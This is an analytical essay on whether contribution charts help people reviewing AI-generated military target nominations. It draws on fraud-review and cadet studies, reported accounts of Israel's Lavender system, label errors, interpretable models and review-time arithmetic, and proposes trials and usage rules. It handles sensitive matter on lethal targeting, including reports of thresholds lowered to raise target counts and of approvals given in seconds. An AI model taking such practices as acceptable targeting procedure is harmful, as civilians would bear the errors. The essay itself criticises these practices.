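### Tasks where explanations helped

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an AI's help, once with explanations and once without. They performed better with explanations, and their confidence and trust also rose. So rising confidence is not a bad sign if decisions also improve.

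*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* also found a benefit from showing similar examples with the AI's answer. People relied on the AI more when it was right and stayed as accurate as they were without it when it was wrong. People and the AI together did better than either alone. Similar examples might also help a target reviewer, but only if the examples' labels were reliable.

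Alufaisan and colleagues mention two more experiments in which explanations improved accuracy, one on judging the fat content of food from pictures and one on spotting fake hotel reviews. They suggest that explanations may help only when the task is highly intuitive. Reading phone records is not that kind of task. DARPA's finding that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong is encouraging, but most of its tests also used images, video or games.

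The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the bars helped them decide where to look, but that they wanted to know whether the highlighted data was accurate. They suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant records came first. For the man who scores 90, the screen could open the contact and handset records and show who registered each phone and when. This might help more than any improvement to the bars.

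### Experiments with military participants

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public who had done the same task in an earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

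The cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong and they could have checked it, compared with 18 percent for the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. This suggests that telling reviewers how well a classifier has performed may be worth the space on the screen. But the cadets differed from the public in many ways besides military training, and no participant saw an explanation.

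The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably a poor measure of distrust. The 516 cadet trials in the analysis are close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to include many in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) comes closer in one respect, because people planned missions with an AI that explained its recommendations, but participants needed no relevant experience. Nitzl et al. (2025) describe an expectation that AI will reduce military intelligence analysts' workload and let them concentrate on assessment. In the fraud study with three analysts, the score saved 28 seconds per purchase, but adding the TreeSHAP chart cut that saving by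 more than half.

In *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023), Stephen Hood, a researcher at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues for testing people and AI together before relying on human oversight. This seems right, because neither a classifier's accuracy nor an analyst's record without it shows how well the two will perform together.

### What carries over from fraud to target review

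The finding that a chart can raise confidence without improving decisions probably applies to target review as well, because the work is so similar.

The numbers from fraud review apply less well to military targeting. A cardholder who finds a fraudulent payment will usually dispute it, so a merchant eventually learns about many of its mistakes. An army seldom gets such confirmation, so its reviewers have little feedback from which to learn when to distrust the score, and its researchers have no reliable answers against which to check the reviewers' decisions.

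Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each dollar of missed fraud as a loss of $3 and each dollar of wrongly declined purchases as a loss of 80 cents, partly because an honest customer can pay another way. A wrongly approved strike can't be undone, but missing a militant can also lead to deaths, so an army has to decide how to weigh the two errors before it can say whether a display improves decisions.

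The fraud analysts averaged about a minute per case. If a reviewer has only 20 seconds, as one Lavender reviewer reportedly did, a chart that takes 16 seconds to read leaves 4 seconds for the records. If he has several hours, the delay hardly matters. The two settings may differ less in their rate of wrong cases, since 15 percent of the purchases were fraudulent and the Israeli army's reported check found about 10 percent of flagged people to be wrong, although the second figure is doubtful.

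### A trial before anyone uses the display

An army could test a display by planting errors in old files and asking its own reviewers to judge them. It should do this on a separate system, because a planted nomination in the live queue could get someone killed. The files also need to look normal and contain different kinds of error:

| Planted case | What the chart shows | What a good reviewer does |
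|---|---|---|
| The contact record contains another man's calls | A long contact bar that looks normal | Finds out who used the phone |
| The handset register has confused two men | A phone bar of 25 | Corrects the record and sees the score fall to 40 |
| One report supplies two contact features | Two bars that seem to confirm each other | Notices the shared origin |
| The man left the group two years ago | The same bars as for a current member | Looks for recent evidence |
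| The location record is wrong but the rest is sound | A location bar of 10 | Corrects the record and judges the remaining evidence |

Planting errors partly solves the problem of unknown answers, because the testers know which records they changed. The test also needs sound nominations, or a reviewer could get a perfect result by rejecting everyone. Several experienced analysts could choose these after a long independent review, although some of their choices may still be wrong.

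The trial should compare at least five displays: the file alone, the file with a score, and the file and score with either a contribution chart, rerun scores or a fake chart. The score without a chart is the essential control. The fake chart shows whether reviewers use the bars or just behave differently because something extra is on the screen. Each reviewer should work with every display, in random order, but never see the same person twice.

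Accuracy alone could hide a dangerous change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gave 290 people different kinds of AI help with finding themes in text, and measured separately how well they could tell cases apart and how readily they said yes. The same measures suit target review. If H is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject and F is the share of sound ones that they reject, then:

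```
sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)
criterion   = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]
```

Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Higher sensitivity means that reviewers are better at telling wrong nominations from sound ones, and a higher criterion means that they are more reluctant to reject anyone. Here is an invented result in which 10 percent of nominations are wrong:

| | Score only | Score and chart |
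|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 60% | 40% |
| Sound nominations rejected | 10% | 4% |
| Correct decisions | 87% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The chart has only made reviewers approve more people, though it seems to improve accuracy by three points. They now approve 60 of every 100 wrong nominations instead of 40.

The trial also needs to be large. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of wrong nominations with the score alone, and the army wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement to 70 percent. It would need about 350 wrong nominations per display. If 10 percent of nominations are wrong, that means 3,500 reviews per display, or almost 300 hours at five minutes each. Thirty reviewers could do this in about 10 hours each per display. The army could save time by making half of the nominations wrong, but reviewers would soon expect errors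 and check more carefully than they do at work.

Testers should also do the following:

1. Write down the analysis plan and the result that would count as success before the trial starts.
2. Use the time limits that reviewers really face, including those on the busiest days, and run some sessions with a quota of approvals.
3. Record which files reviewers open and whether they identify the planted error. Someone who rejects the right man for the wrong reason has not found it.
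4. Ask what the score would be without a particular record, so that misreadings show up.
5. Record confidence and preferences, but do not count them as success. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how well they decided with it.
6. Report results for each kind of planted error. A chart might help reviewers find a wrong handset entry but make them less likely to notice that two features came from one report.

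The army should use the chart only if reviewers catch more wrong nominations with it than with the score alone. If reviewers do better with the rerun scores than with the chart, the screen should show those instead. If they do best with the file alone, the army should keep the score off the screen until the reviewer has made an initial judgement. It should then test that arrangement as well.

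## Deciding what the chart may be used for in target review

An army still has to decide what reviewers may conclude from a chart, even if it passes every software test and helps them do better in a trial. This is because the bars divide up a classifier's score, while the reviewer has to judge whether the army may attack a man.

### A brother on the list

Suppose the man who scores 90 has made 40 calls in three months to a militant on the army's list. The militant is his older brother, and most of the calls were about their mother's medical treatment. The intercepts are genuine and the phone is his own, so C is 1. The contact bar of 45 is correct for the all-zero baseline, and an examiner who recomputed it would get the same number.

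It is a mistake to treat a man's calls to a brother on the list as a sign of membership. If 80 percent of members are in contact with someone on the list, against 20 percent of other men, contact is four times as common among members and is useful evidence about most people. But brothers usually call each other whether or not both of them fight. Among men with a brother on the list, perhaps 95 percent of members and 90 percent of non-members are in touch with him, so the calls hardly help to tell the two groups apart.

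Having a militant brother may be relevant in itself. If 10 percent of men with a militant brother are members, the calls raise this man's chance of being a member from 10 to about 10.5 percent. An analyst who didn't know they were brothers and gave the calls their usual fourfold weight would raise it to 31 percent. The classifier makes much the same mistake because it has no feature for kinship.

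The calls also matter more to the nomination than the bar suggests, since the score is 20 when the model is rerun without contact. This kind of error may be common. Sources told +972 Magazine that Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives by mistake.

### What the reviewer still has to find out

The reviewer first needs to know whether each record is true. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes a case from an Associated Press investigation in which a language model mistranslated the Arabic for "payment" as "payload". The error put people on a target list before someone caught it. A contribution chart would have shown a bar for a feature based on that translation, but not the error.

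Fortune (2025), which carried the investigation, says that faulty data was one way these systems went wrong. An extract on AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, describes a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" that was attached to several people's profiles and contained at least 1,000 students' names from an exam list. Software could turn such an attachment into a feature called "named on a recovered list". The chart would show how many points that feature added, but a reviewer would have to open the file to see that it was about an exam.

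A record may also be accurate but belong to someone else, as when a phone has changed hands. Viveros Alvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, calls for preserving both data provenance and human judgement, but doubts that this is currently achievable. Here, provenance means that the reviewer can see who registered the phone, who used it and how the analyst knows this.

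Even if the record is accurate and about the right man, it may show only that he resembles a member. The chart would show the same bars for a man who takes orders from the militant he calls as for the brother, so the reviewer has to read the calls to tell the two apart.

The bars don't show how often the classifier is wrong about people like him either. One Lavender user told +972 Magazine that officers did not have to be sure about each person, because "you know that statistically it's fine". But the error rate for a particular group can be much higher than the average. Suppose an army has investigated 200 past nominations and found 20 of them wrong. In 25 of the 200, the only listed contact was a close relative, and 15 of those were wrong. The error rate is 10 percent overall, 60 percent for men like this one and under 3 percent for everyone else. With so few cases, the true rate for his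 group could be anywhere from about 41 to 77 percent, but even 41 percent is about four times the average.

Finally, the reviewer has to apply the legal test. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) cites Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires an army to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 50(1) gives no score at which doubt ends. Learning that the calls were between brothers should increase the reviewer's doubt, but it doesn't change the score or the bars in the chart.

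Membership is only part of the decision to strike. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it requires an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. That assessment depends on facts such as who else is in the building, which a membership score doesn't cover.

### How a faithful chart repeats a labelling mistake

If the analysts' labels are wrong, a faithful chart will reproduce their mistake. Suppose 1,000 people often call a rescue dispatcher. Analysts labelled 600 of them as members because they counted civil defence workers as members, but only 50 belong to the armed wing. That is 5 percent, the same share as in the rest of the population. If the other labels are right, a classifier that learned the labels perfectly would give these 1,000 people 60 points and everyone else 5.

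A person who calls the dispatcher would have a bar of 55 for those calls, compared with someone who does not. If the score is meant to measure membership of the armed wing, the bar should be zero, because the calls are no evidence for or against membership. But 55 is the correct bar for this classifier, and the rerun test would confirm it.

A better explanation method can't fix this. If a method shortened the bar to zero, the chart would be closer to the truth about these people, but it would misrepresent the classifier. The army has to correct the labels and retrain the classifier, or stop using it.

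The chart might still help someone find the mistake. A long bar beside "calls to a rescue dispatcher" should worry anyone who knows what a dispatcher does, much as the snow in the wolf pictures worried the students. A bar labelled "communication pattern similar to members" would hide the same mistake. A more reliable check is to have analysts reclassify a random sample of people using the legal definition, without seeing the scores or the old labels. This is slow, but without it the army could keep testing its classifier against the same wrong labels.

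### The legal case for explanations, and two doubts about it

*Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), a Lieber Institute essay by the West Point professor Scott Sullivan, argues that the law of targeting requires more explainability. Commanders have to use reasonable judgement to distinguish civilians from lawful targets. This is especially hard when civilians may be taking a direct part in hostilities, because direct participation has no agreed definition. Under a US naval handbook, forces must make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available. Sullivan doubts that commanders can do that if they don't know what a recommendation is based on.

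The essay similarly argues that an army's precautions must include verifying its targets, and that a commander can hardly do this without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. Sullivan criticises governments for moving away from explainability. NATO's revised AI strategy sets no specific goals for it, and the US-led political declaration on military AI calls for transparent methods and data but doesn't mention explaining a model's outputs.

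This is a strong argument for giving reviewers the records, but a weaker one for giving them a contribution chart. Verification requires both the information and the weights, and the chart shows only one way of dividing the weights. A commander who saw a bar of 45 for contact would still not know that the two men were brothers.

Wood argues that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters. An explanation short enough to read in combat will probably leave out subtle factors, and a complete one may take too long and require an engineer's training. Explanations can also mislead. In an example Wood takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlighted nearly the same parts of one photograph of a dog.

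Wood worries more that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and field systems without people who know them well. A military dog handler can't see the dog's reasons, but learns from long experience when it will behave unpredictably. Wood wants people to become similarly familiar with AI systems, and cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines, and thinks a more explainable system would not have addressed the main problem.

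The comparison with dogs works less well for target scores. A handler soon sees whether the dog behaved as expected, but a target reviewer rarely gets that kind of feedback, so experience could just make the reviewer more comfortable with the score. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to miss some lawful targets to avoid attacking civilians. One of Lavender's users described lowering the threshold on days without enough targets, which produces more targets at a greater risk of attacking civilians.

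Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, put more weight on what commanders decide before anyone reads an explanation. Commanders should ask what the system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well people and the system perform together. Models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits. The phone feature in the example score could fail the same way in wartime.

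They recommend rules for when to stop using a system, examinations for its operators, repeated certification of whole units, a safety officer in each unit, and incident records that others can learn from. Applied to the example score, such rules could require the army to suspend the phone feature until someone had checked it on wartime records, and could forbid officers from lowering the threshold without new tests. A reviewer could not achieve either by reading individual charts more carefully.

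But the rules work only if commanders still follow them when they want more targets. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israeli officers supervised Lavender and the Gospel closely before October 2023 and much less afterwards. Any such limit should therefore name someone outside the targeting unit who can suspend use of the score.

For target review, testing and limits on use should probably come before any explanation, because they can keep a bad score from reaching the reviewer. But they provide no information about the individual man, so Sullivan's demand for the basis of each recommendation still applies, and the records meet it better than the chart does.

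### Models simple enough to read

Rudin proposes a more radical solution. For high-stakes decisions, she argues, people should use models that are simple enough to read instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The example score is such a model, and the screen could print it in full:

```
Start with 10 points.
Add 20 for contact with a listed person.
Add 10 for the location pattern.
Add 50 more if the person has contact and often changes phones.
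```

This takes about as long to read as the chart, and the reviewer needs no baseline to understand it. It also shows that nobody without contact can score more than 20. A reviewer who discounts the brother's calls can see that the other records cannot support a nomination under this rule.

The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. The Lieber Institute's essay calls this belief the "performance-explainability tradeoff" and says that black boxes may or may not perform better. Rudin disputes that the tradeoff is necessary, particularly for tabular data with meaningful features. An army could compare both kinds of model on its own data if it had reliable labels.

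A less accurate model could still lead to fewer wrong approvals. Suppose a black box makes 100 wrong nominations out of 1,000, and reviewers catch 40 of them, so 60 get through. If a readable model made 120 wrong nominations, fewer than 60 would get through if reviewers caught more than half. They might, because they can see from the printed rule which record to check, but an army would have to test this.

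Readable models have other limits. A rule with 500 terms is no easier to use than a black box, and militants who learned a short rule could avoid triggering it. A simple model trained on the wrong labels is still wrong, but its rule would include "add 55 for calls to a rescue dispatcher", which someone would probably question before the army used it. The case for a readable model seems strong when a score is built from a few yes-or-no records, and an army that prefers a black box should have to show what it gains.

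### What could replace the bars

If the army keeps its black-box model, the screen could still show reviewers more useful information than a contribution chart does. The table compares the options for the brother's case. The time for the chart comes from the fraud analysts who took 16 seconds longer per case with a TreeSHAP chart. The other times are rough estimates.

| Display | What the reviewer learns about this man | Reading time | Main weakness |
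|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart | Contact has the longest bar | About 16 seconds | The bar looks normal |
| Rerun score for each source | Without contact he scores 20 | 10 to 20 seconds | It does not show whether the contact is innocent |
| Underlying record | He was calling his brother about their mother | 10 minutes to several hours | It takes time, and may need a translator |
| Error rate for similar cases | Past nominations like his were often wrong | 10 to 20 seconds | The army needs past cases that it has checked independently |
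| Reasons against the nomination | He has an ordinary reason for the calls | 1 to 5 minutes | Someone has to look for the reasons |

Rerun scores are the easiest replacement, but a reviewer who stopped there would still approve the brother.

Error rates need careful wording. The Lieber Institute's post on facial recognition warns that a misleadingly high confidence score can anchor a commander's judgement, so that later evidence has too little effect. Probasco and colleagues suggest describing past cases instead of making a prediction. A system could report how often unrest followed the same indicators in the past, instead of stating that "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". A target screen could likewise state how many past nominations like this one were checked and how many of those turned out to be wrong.

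A list of reasons against the nomination would make the reviewer consider an innocent explanation before deciding. Probasco and colleagues describe a related US research program, REASON, which is developing software to evaluate and challenge intelligence analysts' conclusions. They also warn that language models can invent a justification that fits what the user expects. Each reason against a nomination should therefore link to a record, and someone outside the unit that nominated the man should search for these reasons. An empty list must not count as evidence against him, because it may only mean that nobody looked hard enough.

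These displays work best together. For the brother, the screen could show:

```
Target score 90. Threshold 60.
Score without the contact record: 20.

Contact record   40 calls to a listed militant in three months.
                 The civil register lists both men as sons of the
                 same parents. [Open calls and translations]

In 15 of 25 similar past nominations, where the only listed contact was a close relative, investigators found that the man was not a member.

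Reasons against  31 of the 40 calls concern their mother's treatment.
                 No source places him at a military site.
```

This screen has no bars. The reviewer could find the family tie in under a minute but would need longer to check the translations and the civil register entry.

### How much time the reviewer has

Reported review times vary widely. According to the Associated Press extract on AI for Less Suffering, a team of up to 20 people once took a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, and with AI the military was approving hundreds a week. Dwoskin reports that Israeli vetting took between three minutes and five hours, and one Lavender user reported 20 seconds. These times are not all for the same task, because approving a strike also involves choosing a weapon and estimating harm to civilians. But 20 seconds is only enough time to read one of the short displays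 in the table, not the record itself.

American commanders value AI's speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said in March 2026 that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. It also reports that the Maven Smart System let 20 people do targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. In Task & Purpose, retired general Votel supports using AI to help select targets because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, also a retired general, distinguishes AI that supports the process from AI that controls it.

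Critics doubt that this distinction holds under time pressure. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that it is superficial if people just approve what the software recommends. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) avoids assuming that "support" systems support people, because some seem to reduce the human role. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

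Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports the most extreme figure in this debate, a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Not every tactical decision is a strike, and if 20 people shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That still would not be enough time to read 40 intercepted calls.

An army can spend more time on review and still keep most of the speed. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* says that about 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Spending 30 minutes on the records for each would take 500 hours, which about 63 people could cover by working one eight-hour shift each. That is roughly 3 percent of the 1,980 people whom Maven reportedly made unnecessary for targeting work. The comparison is crude, because the targets in Iran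 were often sites rather than people and checking records requires trained analysts. But it suggests that the time available for review depends heavily on how many people an army assigns to it.

If a fighter is about to fire a rocket, people could die during a long review. But a months-old pattern of phone records is rarely the reason for such a strike. +972 Magazine's sources said officers waited for people on Lavender's list to return home, usually at night, before bombing them. One source who defended the system said of junior militants that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in checking them. If these accounts are right, the army often had time to read the record and chose not to assign staff to do it. The IDF denies that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

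An army could set a minimum review time and treat a nomination as rejected if nobody has read the record by the deadline. It should also save the score, the records and whatever the reviewer saw. A US military spokesperson told Airwars that there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). If investigators don't know whether a strike used AI, they cannot investigate whether a chart misled someone.

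New rules may reach this stage of targeting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House defence bill that would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to mission planning. Whatever Congress decides, an army that puts contribution charts on reviewers' screens could adopt rules like these:

### Permitted and excluded uses

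| Use of the chart | Permitted? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which record to open first | Yes | The reviewer also sees the rerun scores and opens every record that the nomination depends on |
| Pausing a nomination because a bar looks odd | Yes | Someone checks the record before the case continues |
| Looking for faults in the classifier or its labels | Yes | Developers compare many cases and confirm any fault by other means |
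| Investigating a past strike | Yes, with limits | The investigator has the saved model and data, and recomputes the bars |
| Estimating the score without a record | No | The rerun test gives the actual score |
| Treating a bar as evidence that the man is a member | No | A bar of 45 can come from calls to a brother |
| Treating several bars as independent confirmation | No | They may come from one report |
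| Skipping a record because its bar is short or missing | No | The nomination may still depend on it |
| Settling doubt about whether the man is a civilian | No | The bars contain no information about his legal status |
| Justifying a shorter review or fewer reviewers | No | Reading the chart does not replace reading the record |
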